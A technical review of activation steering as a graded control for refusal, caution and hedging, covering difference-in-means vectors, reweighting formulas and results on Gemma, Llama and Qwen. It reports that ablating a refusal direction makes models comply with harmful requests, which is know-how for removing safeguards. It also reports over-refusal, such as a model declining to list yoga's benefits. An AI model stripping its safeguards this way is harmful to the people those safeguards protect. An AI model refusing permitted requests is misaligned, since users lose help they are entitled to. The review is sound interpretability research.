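# Graded control of caution, refusal and hedging in language models through activation steering

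## Steering vectors, refusal and what graded control would require

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model is running, without retraining it or rewording its instructions. It shifts the model's internal numbers along a direction that corresponds to some behaviour, such as declining a request. A multiplier, the steering strength, sets how far the numbers move. Because the strength can take any value, steering is a natural candidate for adjusting a chat assistant's caution, so that a children's homework service could raise it and a toxicology laboratory could lower it. This would require behaviour to change gradually with steering strength, which is not guaranteed. The best-known result on refusal concerns turning it on or off rather than adjusting it by degrees.

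### From text to activations

Chat assistants run on transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the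 process.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Steering can work because information in the stream persists until a later layer removes it. A vector added from outside at one layer is carried to all later layers, just as that layer's own output would be.

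### Building and applying a steering vector

Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If so, comparing activations with and without a behaviour should reveal its direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction of refusal with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran both sets through a model and recorded the activations at the same layer and token position, just after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. They then averaged each set and subtracted:

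v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is a difference-in-means vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as English grammar or the chat format, and leaves a vector that points from typical harmless activations towards typical harmful ones. The procedure gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

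Steering with the vector takes one line, here in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation instead deletes the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

h ← h − (v̂ · h) v̂

where v̂ is v rescaled to length one and the dot product v̂ · h measures how much of h points in that direction. A toy case with two dimensions shows the difference. Let the harmful average be (5, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1), so that v = (4, 0). For a harmless request at (1, 3), addition with α = 0.5 gives (3, 3), and with α = 1 it gives (5, 3), level with the harmful average along v. Ablation gives (0, 3), and would do so whatever the first number had been. Addition moves an activation by a fixed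 amount from wherever it started. Ablation sends every activation to the same place along v and has no strength to adjust.

The size of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v. Arditi and colleagues did not rescale the vector, so its length was the distance between the two averages. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, rescaled theirs to length one and used α = 100 on Google's Gemma 2 9B but α = 2.5 on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

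### Development from 2023 to 2024

Researchers had already found a direction in image generators that corresponds to smiling, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model by gradient descent, which required a new search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided this search by running a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and using the difference between the activations as the vector. With that vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

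A single pair of prompts contains a lot of accidental detail, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited under the lead author's earlier surname, Rimsky). Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The team steered Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including refusal, and wrote that the multiplier allows "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior".

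Their figures support a weaker claim. At multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86, so refusal rose with the multiplier, but unevenly. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the values were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so a multiplier of +1 slightly reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase, compared with 0. The authors restricted the range of multipliers because larger ones made free-form answers worse.

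Arditi and colleagues then made refusal the standard case for steering. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it at every layer made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. Both interventions are extreme settings that remove the whole component or add the whole vector, so they leave open how the models would behave at intermediate strengths.

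### Refusal, over-refusal, caution and hedging

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a user's request. When Arditi and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to write a defamatory article about a US president, it generated a refusal stating that it could not create content that defames anyone. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests a model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. One is about where to buy a can of coke, which Llama 2 treated as a request for illegal drugs.

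Caution lies between refusal and full compliance, and includes warnings, partial help and safer alternatives. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. A cautious answer might explain in general terms how fireworks ignite, leave out the figures and recommend a licensed operator. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) divides the range of responses into five strategies: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance is easy to miss because the answer is general but doesn't mention that details were left out. It is also common. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models with biological research prompts, nine of 18 frontier models showed a pattern of acknowledging a risk and still giving some substantive help. A strict refusal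 rate does not count such answers.

Unlike caution, which concerns harm, hedging concerns whether a claim is true. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the verbal uncertainty of an answer as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it. A model that answers "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" when asked for the 29th largest city in England hedges more than one that answers "Bournemouth".

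### Two meanings of "graded"

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether steering made each answer more cautious or only made refusals more frequent. If some steering strength gives a refusal rate of 50% on a hundred requests, the model may have flatly refused fifty and answered the other fifty in full. Or it may have become more reserved in all hundred answers, with the scorer counting half of them as refusals. A developer who wants an assistant to be "a bit more careful" probably wants more caution within each answer, and would be unhappy if the assistant refused a larger share of customers and answered the rest as before.

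A smooth rise in the refusal rate doesn't show which of these cases holds. Arditi and colleagues generated answers by always taking the most probable token, so each request has one answer at a given strength, and they scored that answer 0 or 1. A refusal rate measured this way can rise gradually only if different requests switch to refusal at different strengths. With random sampling, the model may refuse the same request three times in ten, but each answer can still be either a full refusal or full compliance.

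This problem is familiar in biology. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* describes muscle cells that respond to insulin by taking up glucose either fully or not at all. The cells have different thresholds, so the organism as a whole shows a graded response. Conversely, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* explains that some yes-or-no data come from applying a cutoff to an effect that varies in severity, while others, such as data on malformations, may have no underlying gradation.

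Refusal could be of either kind, and the usual scoring does not show which. The rule that Arditi and colleagues used counts any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the answer then gives the user everything they wanted. Röttger and colleagues, who read the answers themselves, found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of their safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A yes-or-no label could therefore put its over-refusal rate at 38% or nearly 60%, depending on how it treats partial refusals. Finer scales exist. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10, Ji and colleagues had a judge model score the doubt in each answer, and the annotation scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records partial compliance as a separate category.

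Older models may be especially likely to behave in an all-or-nothing way. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright. With GPT-5, it began rewarding the most helpful answer within safety limits. A model that has learned only the two extremes may have few intermediate answers for a steering vector to bring out.

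### Four tests of graded control

Write R(α) for the amount of a behaviour at strength α, whether that is a share of requests or an average score within answers. A setting that deserves the name of a dial would have to pass four tests:

- Monotonicity: if α₁ < α₂, then R(α₁) ≤ R(α₂). Turning the setting up never yields less of the behaviour.
- Smoothness: a small change in α produces a small change in R(α) across the whole usable range.
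- Standardization: a given α produces the same amount of the behaviour whatever the prompt.
- Selectivity: the model's other behaviour stays as it was at α = 0.

Monotonicity is the least demanding of these requirements and the most widely accepted. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make it part of their definition of a refusal direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) includes the same requirement under the name "intuitiveness". Steering does not always meet it, as the sycophancy figures from Llama 2 suggest. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, some methods oscillate as α varies, so the strength that looks best in calibration may be an isolated peak.

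Graded control requires refusal to increase gradually with steering strength, not just monotonically. If a model refuses nothing up to α = 1.0 and everything from α = 1.1, the refusal rate R never falls as α increases, but there is no usable intermediate level. Testing for smoothness requires many closely spaced strengths, all below the point where the text loses coherence, and a measure that can register intermediate values. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steered models changed their choices between extraverted and introverted statements in steps, and attributes this to the forced-choice format.

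*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduces the term standardized steering, in which a setting of 1 should induce the behaviour and a setting of 0 should produce its absence. Plain addition does not meet this definition, because at α = 0 it leaves the model unchanged. An unmodified Llama 3 8B gives career advice but refuses to write a botnet, so the same setting results in compliance with one request and refusal of the other.

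Full standardization is a strange goal for refusal, though, because a model that passed the test perfectly would decline career advice as often as it declined requests for help with botnets. Marshall and colleagues say that standardization suits total control of a behaviour and may be unwanted where the aim is only to bias the model. A developer more plausibly needs a setting that fixes how risky a request must be before the model declines it, and that keeps this threshold the same across topics. The strict definition makes more sense for hedging, or for the number of warnings in an answer, if the developer wants the same amount everywhere.

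Selectivity has the widest scope because "other behaviour" includes knowledge, style and coherence. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask that a steering intervention be minimally entangled with other behaviours, and count it as a success only if the answer remains coherent. For refusal, the most concerning side effect is over-refusal, because steering a model to decline more harmful requests can also make it decline harmless ones.

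There are also less obvious side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a replacement vector with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts, and ablating it lowered the score only to 56.7. Ordinary prompts have side effects too. When *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked models to change properties of a text, such as its reading difficulty or formality, every model tested also changed properties that the prompt had not mentioned.

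## How output probabilities respond to steering strength

Adding αv to an activation moves it in proportion to α. The model's output probabilities do not change in proportion, because they must add up to 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the exact relationship for a simplified language model. In that model, the probability of the target behaviour rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases, while most individual tokens become more likely up to some strength, then less likely. Real models mostly follow this pattern at moderate strengths, but at high strengths their text breaks down. One recent experiment produced a vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths.

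### The reweighting formula

The simplified model has no layers and stores one vector h for each context (the text so far). It multiplies h by a matrix W to get token scores, then converts them into probabilities with softmax, as a transformer does after its last layer. Adding αv to h changes the token scores from Wh to Wh + αWv, so each token's score changes by a fixed amount per unit of α.

With a difference-in-means vector, that amount has a simple meaning. Multiplying by W preserves averages and differences, so Wv is the average score over the positive contexts, which show the target concept, minus the average score over the negative ones. A token's score is also the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and softmax ignores such constants. Each unit of α therefore adds the following amount to the score of token z:

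M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. A token with M = 2 is typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after a positive context as after a negative one, and a token with M = −1 is about 0.37 times as likely. Taking exponentials of the new scores gives the probability after steering:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

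Here p(z) is the probability without steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The derivation assumes that scores are linear in h and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. To prove results about whole concepts, the authors assume more:

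- The vocabulary divides into non-overlapping concepts of equal size.
- Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- Each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.

Under these conditions, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a definite set of tokens. Refusal has no such set, since "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I recommend the earlier train".

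### An example with three openings

Suppose a chat model can open its answer to a request with "Sorry", "However" or "Sure", which stand for refusal, a cautious answer and full compliance. In this invented case the unsteered probabilities are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, and the values of M are 2, 1 and −1. The formula then gives these percentages, rounded:

| α | "Sorry" | "However" | "Sure" | "Sorry" or "However" |
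|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 18 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 21 | 31 | 48 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 37 | 21 | 79 |
| 2 | 61 | 33 | 7 | 93 |
| 3 | 83 | 17 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

"However" becomes more likely until α is about 1.5 and then fades, even though steering favours it throughout. The reason is visible in the rate at which a token's probability changes:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

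where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as its own M is above this average. At α = 0 the average is −0.78, because "Sure" dominates, and both other openings gain. As "Sorry" takes over, the average climbs. It reaches 1 at α ≈ 1.5, and from then on "However" loses more to "Sorry" than it takes from "Sure".

The combined probability of cautious openings, shown in the last column, rises smoothly with steering strength, but this total hides a change in the mix. Without steering, "However" is four times as likely as "Sorry", and at α = 3 it is only a fifth as likely. A developer who wanted more cautious answers, rather than more refusals, would have to stay near the middle of the range.

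If the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments, the cautious answer appears only in a very narrow range of strengths. The answer opens with "Sure" below α = 1.21, "However" from 1.21 to 1.39, and "Sorry" above that. A test at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 would miss the cautious answer, so the model would appear to go directly from complying to refusing.

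The useful range also depends on the request. Suppose a more suspicious request starts with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 and has the same values of M. "However" is then the most likely opening only between α = 0.26 and α = 0.41, so no single strength makes it the most likely opening for both requests. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the position of the peak depends on the context, and they suggest choosing α separately for each prompt.

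### From single tokens to whole concepts

The authors proved that this rise and fall is typical. As steering strength increases, the probability of every token peaks once, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Tokens with the highest M, like "Sorry" in the example, keep getting more likely, and tokens with the lowest M keep getting less likely. The authors infer that there is a "sweet spot" where the model already favours the target concept but has not yet concentrated its probability on a few words.

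For the target concept as a whole, let F(α) be the total probability of its tokens. Adding up the rates of change gives

dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The difference in brackets is always positive for the target concept, so F never falls as α increases. The factor F(1 − F) produces the S-shape. It is 0.25 when F is 50% but only about 0.01 when F is 1%, so with the same difference in M, a small increase in α raises F about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

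Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the solution as a tanh function, a standard S-shaped curve, of a quantity that varies with α. Any curve that rises between 0 and 1 can be written this way, so the form alone does little to restrict the curve's shape. The limit on steepness is more informative. The difference in brackets can never exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary, so F can never rise faster than a quarter of that gap per unit of α. In the example, the gap is 3 and the limit is 75 percentage points per unit. The simplified model therefore passes the smoothness test if the steps in α are small enough.

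If a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of steering strength. The paper describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered level, but its formula gives zero.

The paper describes itself as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already derived an S-shaped lower bound on a behaviour score. The bound follows a tanh curve in the steering coefficient and is valid up to a certain coefficient.

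Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived a similar curve from probability theory in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a concept, and steering as a change in the concept's prior, which is its probability before any evidence. Both then add to the logarithm of the odds, and converting log-odds back into a probability gives an S-curve. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. They varied the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt, up to 128, for five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Their fitted model's predictions for held-out data correlated with the actual probabilities at r = 0.98.

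Yes-or-no questions are a favourable case for steering, because there is no intermediate answer and no long text that could become incoherent. Even so, the experiment revealed an obstacle to graded control. Because the effects of the prompt and the steering add up, a prompt can bring the model close to the steep part of the curve, where a slight increase in α changes its behaviour abruptly. A setting that a developer tested on short prompts could therefore have a much larger effect late in a long conversation.

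The S-shape also means that no single number describes how steerable a model is. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fits dose-response curves and rejects a proportional, linear response. It notes that the slope depends on the steering strength at which it is measured and falls to zero once the behaviour reaches its ceiling.

### The cost of steering, and the limit at extreme strengths

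Steering also changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so a lower value means better prediction. Near α = 0, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the loss increases by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and the loss curve is flat at its lowest point. Light steering is therefore cheap, and halving a small α cuts its cost to a quarter. For the first request in the example, the loss rises by only 0.002 at α = 0.1 but by 0.08 at α = 0.5.

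The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true if performance means reproducing the training data, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. But a developer who steers a model wants some of its predictions to change, so a small rise in loss on the training data isn't a defect in itself, though it is one if the model also loses knowledge or fluency.

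At extreme strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. Real transformers behave differently because they rescale activations to a standard length before each block and before computing the final scores. When α is very large, αv outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and only the direction of v is left after rescaling. The scores then approach fixed values that depend on v and the output matrix but not on the prompt. Once the scores stop changing, so do the next-token probabilities, and the loss stops rising.

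Rescaling matters at ordinary strengths too. Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its length, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) analyses these two effects separately. Rescaling restores the original length but keeps the new direction, and equal pushes along v turn the activation less and less as it nears v's direction. Suppose an activation of length 10 is at right angles to v. A push of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, a second by another 18, and a third by only 8. If the activation had length 20, the first push would turn it by just 27 degrees. Equal increases in α therefore turn an activation by unequal amounts, and the same α can turn two tokens' activations by different amounts.

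### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered for 12 concepts, including character traits and moods such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as mathematics and medicine. Refusal was not among them, so its response to steering strength needs to be measured separately.

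The researchers built each difference-in-means vector from two sets of 500 texts. Gemma 3 12B wrote the positive set, which displayed the concept. The negative set displayed the opposite or, in other runs, consisted of texts that the steered model produced from an empty prompt.

The probabilities of individual tokens changed much as the formula predicts. When the researchers steered a middle or late layer, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which suggests that steering harms more than the prediction of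 web text.

The evidence for the S-curve is weaker. At each strength, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but in the paper's appendix the team describes the prediction as only "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering early layers gave erratic results. For some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated.

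Another deviation was partly a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the share of answers labelled evil rose early, dipped and then rose again. Many answers in the early rise contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the early spike. A measured dose-response curve therefore depends on both the judge model and the steered model. The same error could occur with caution if a judge counted every answer that mentions a risk as cautious.

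### Why trait scores rise and then fall

In a larger survey of behaviours, stronger steering eventually produced less of the target trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, writing styles and undesirable tendencies such as deception. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

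Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for answers from models that were only prompted to adopt the behaviour. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

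The position of the peak was hard to predict. Bas and Novak expected behaviours with a larger separation between positive and negative examples to be easier to steer, but found practically no correlation (r = −0.045). Dataset size did matter for a vegan persona, where vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed. A coefficient that works for one vector may therefore be wrong for a vector built from more examples of the same behaviour.

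The two studies measured different things, which could explain why one found an S-curve and the other an inverted U. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge model to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A string such as "laughter joyful laughter" would count as joy, so the score could stay high after the text became incoherent. Bas and Novak's judge used a separate rubric for each trait to score how strongly a response exhibited it. Incoherent text would probably score low for a trait such as extraversion because it is poor evidence of personality.

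Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a way to connect the two curves by separating preference, the model's tendency towards a concept rather than its opposite, from utility, its ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer. They assume the two are independent, so the probability of a usable answer that shows the concept is their product. Suppose stronger steering raises preference from 50% to 90% to 99%, while utility falls from 95% to 60% to 10%. The product then rises from 48% to 54% before falling to 10%, an inverted U that results from multiplying a rising S-curve by a falling curve.

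The team measured both quantities on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B by comparing the probabilities of paired answers, one that showed the concept and one that showed its opposite. At small steering strengths, the log-odds of preference rose almost linearly, as the reweighting formula predicts. At larger strengths, they leveled off. The formula doesn't predict this plateau, but the rescaling inside transformers would produce it. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

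Xu and colleagues suggest that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region of activation space, and that strong steering pushes them outside it, where later layers can no longer process them reliably. Curves based on this idea fit their measurements closely. The fit doesn't prove that such a region exists, but separating preference from utility is useful either way. If utility collapses before preference has passed the middle of its S-curve, the steering strengths that would produce the upper half of the curve are unusable.

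Taimeskhanov and colleagues turn these findings into a two-step rule for choosing α:

1. Find the largest strength at which the model still works properly, before its probability concentrates on a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt.
2. Between zero and that limit, choose the strength that gives the most of the target concept while a measure of quality, such as cross-entropy, stays within a set budget.

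The rule narrows the search, but both steps still require measurements on the model being steered. It also gives a single best strength, while graded control would need several, each chosen to produce a particular level of the behaviour. For refusal, the budget would have to include harmless requests that the model declines, which cross-entropy on web text does not measure.

### One vector, four tasks

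All these curves show how much of one behaviour a vector produces, on the assumption that a higher strength means more of the same behaviour. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, stated this assumption in 2024 under the name "intensity as scaling", the idea that the length of a feature's vector represents how intense the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. It is part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions.

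*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. Hewitt trained one steering vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steers the model for only one task, and the task is different each time. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Turning up this vector replaces one behaviour with another instead of intensifying it. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

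The reweighting formula allows a mild version of this. In the example with three openings, the most likely token changes from "Sure" to "However" to "Sorry" as α increases, and a larger vocabulary could have more such stages. Under the formula, each new most likely token must have a higher M than the last. With a difference-in-means vector, a higher M means that the token is more typical of the positive prompts relative to the negative ones. The stages would therefore tend to be related, unlike four separate tasks.

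One objection is that Hewitt's vector is artificial. He found it by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the desired responses became likely, and he optimised it to behave differently at different strengths. A difference-in-means vector is computed from the model's own activations and is not optimised for such behaviour. Hewitt sees no reason to call difference-in-means vectors more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

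Other findings support part of this reply. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the model's own direction for the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many simpler components. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 components of a vector in at most 0.4% of cases. This could also mean that sparse autoencoders are a poor guide to a model's concepts, but either way, a vector's success at steering is weak evidence that it is the model's own direction for the concept.

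Hewitt proves that such directions exist in ordinary language models, but not that they are common or that any difference-in-means vector for refusal behaves like this. He also says that some directions may be truly linear. The mostly S-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured suggest that difference-in-means vectors usually produce more of the same concept as steering strength increases over a moderate range. Their vector for evil is a partial exception, since at low strengths it produced sad and cold language rather than malice. A refusal vector could similarly produce apologies or a gloomy tone before it produces refusals, and counting only refusals would miss this.

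## Refusal and over-refusal as strength rises

Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and both refusal rates approach 100% if the steering is strong enough. A useful caution setting therefore has to stay in the range where the refusal rate for harmful requests is well above the rate for harmless ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the model with the fullest published measurements, that range lies at low strengths, and stronger steering adds almost only refusals of harmless requests. When steered the other way to reduce over-refusal, the model still refuses most plainly harmful requests but becomes easier to trick with adversarial prompts.

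### Eleven refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal vector from harmful requests, but models decline requests for other reasons too, so Joad and colleagues built a separate difference-in-means vector for each of 11 categories drawn from four public datasets. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a language model cannot do, such as transcribing audio or having a personal history. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and the last comes from XSTest, the over-refusal test. For each vector, they used 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

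The vectors for different categories point in clearly different directions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but −0.06 between incomplete requests and XSTest. Vectors from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.96, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

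The researchers tested all the vectors on the same 200 prompts, which they had sorted into four pools of 50:

- harmful requests that the unsteered model refused
- harmful requests that it answered
- harmless requests that it refused
- harmless requests that it answered

Half of each kind were refusals, so the refusal rate and the over-refusal rate both start at 50% by construction. Both rates can therefore rise or fall, but their levels don't describe ordinary use, where a model refuses far fewer than half of harmless requests. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, labelled the answers.

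The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged separately over the seven safety-related vectors (including the one from XSTest) and the four vectors for impossible or unclear requests. Figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in percentage points.

| α | Safety: harmful refused | Safety: harmless refused | Gap | Impossible or unclear: harmful refused | Impossible or unclear: harmless refused | Gap |
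|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 24 | 71 | 93 | 22 | 71 |
| 30 | 98 | 65 | 33 | 94 | 39 | 55 |
| 60 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 97 | 63 | 34 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 93 | 6 |

The safety vectors saturate at lower strengths than the other four. At α = 60, each safety vector made Gemma refuse at least 96% of the harmless requests, and the one for professional advice had already reached 82% at α = 30. Of the other four, the vector for incomplete requests rose most slowly, to 47% at α = 60 and 88% at α = 100.

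Joad and colleagues conclude that the 11 directions act as one shared control. On average, the safety vectors gave 98% refusal and 65% over-refusal at α = 30, while the others gave 97% and 63% at α = 60. These averages support the conclusion in that both groups reach almost the same combination of rates, although the second group needs twice the strength. The test was not very demanding, because refusal of harmful requests was already above 90% at the lowest strength for nearly every vector, which left only a few percentage points for them to differ.

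The researchers describe choosing the smallest steering strength that gives at least 90% refusal while limiting over-refusal. On Gemma, α = 10 would have been enough for ten of the 11 vectors, but the main results use α = 100, where over-refusal was 93% or more. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, the strengths used for the main results also made the model refuse at least 85% of harmless requests with ten of the 11 vectors. The exception on both models was the vector for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal and over-refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

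Adding any one of the 11 vectors made Gemma refuse nearly everything, but removing any one of them undid at most 14% of its refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that turning a caution setting down will reduce refusals as much as turning it up increases them.

### The start and the middle of the curves

Gemma's over-refusal rate starts at 50% by construction, falls to 20–29% at α = 10, and then rises. Taken at face value, this means that weak steering towards refusal made Gemma refuse fewer harmless requests, which would fail the test of monotonicity.

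More likely, the 50% starting point is wrong. It comes from how the researchers sorted the prompts, and a new run of the unsteered model may not reproduce it. When they separately tested a series of strengths on Llama 3 8B, the unsteered model refused 44% of harmful and 26% of harmless requests, although the same sorting should have given 50% for both. These rates are also uncertain, because the accuracy figures reported beside them don't follow from them. If Gemma's real starting point was similar, its over-refusal may have changed little up to α = 10 and then risen.

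The Llama series also shows that an experiment can easily miss the most important part of a curve. With the general safety vector, over-refusal was 26% at α = 0, 31% at α = 1, and 100% at α = 2.5, the next strength measured, so almost the entire rise took place between two neighbouring measurements.

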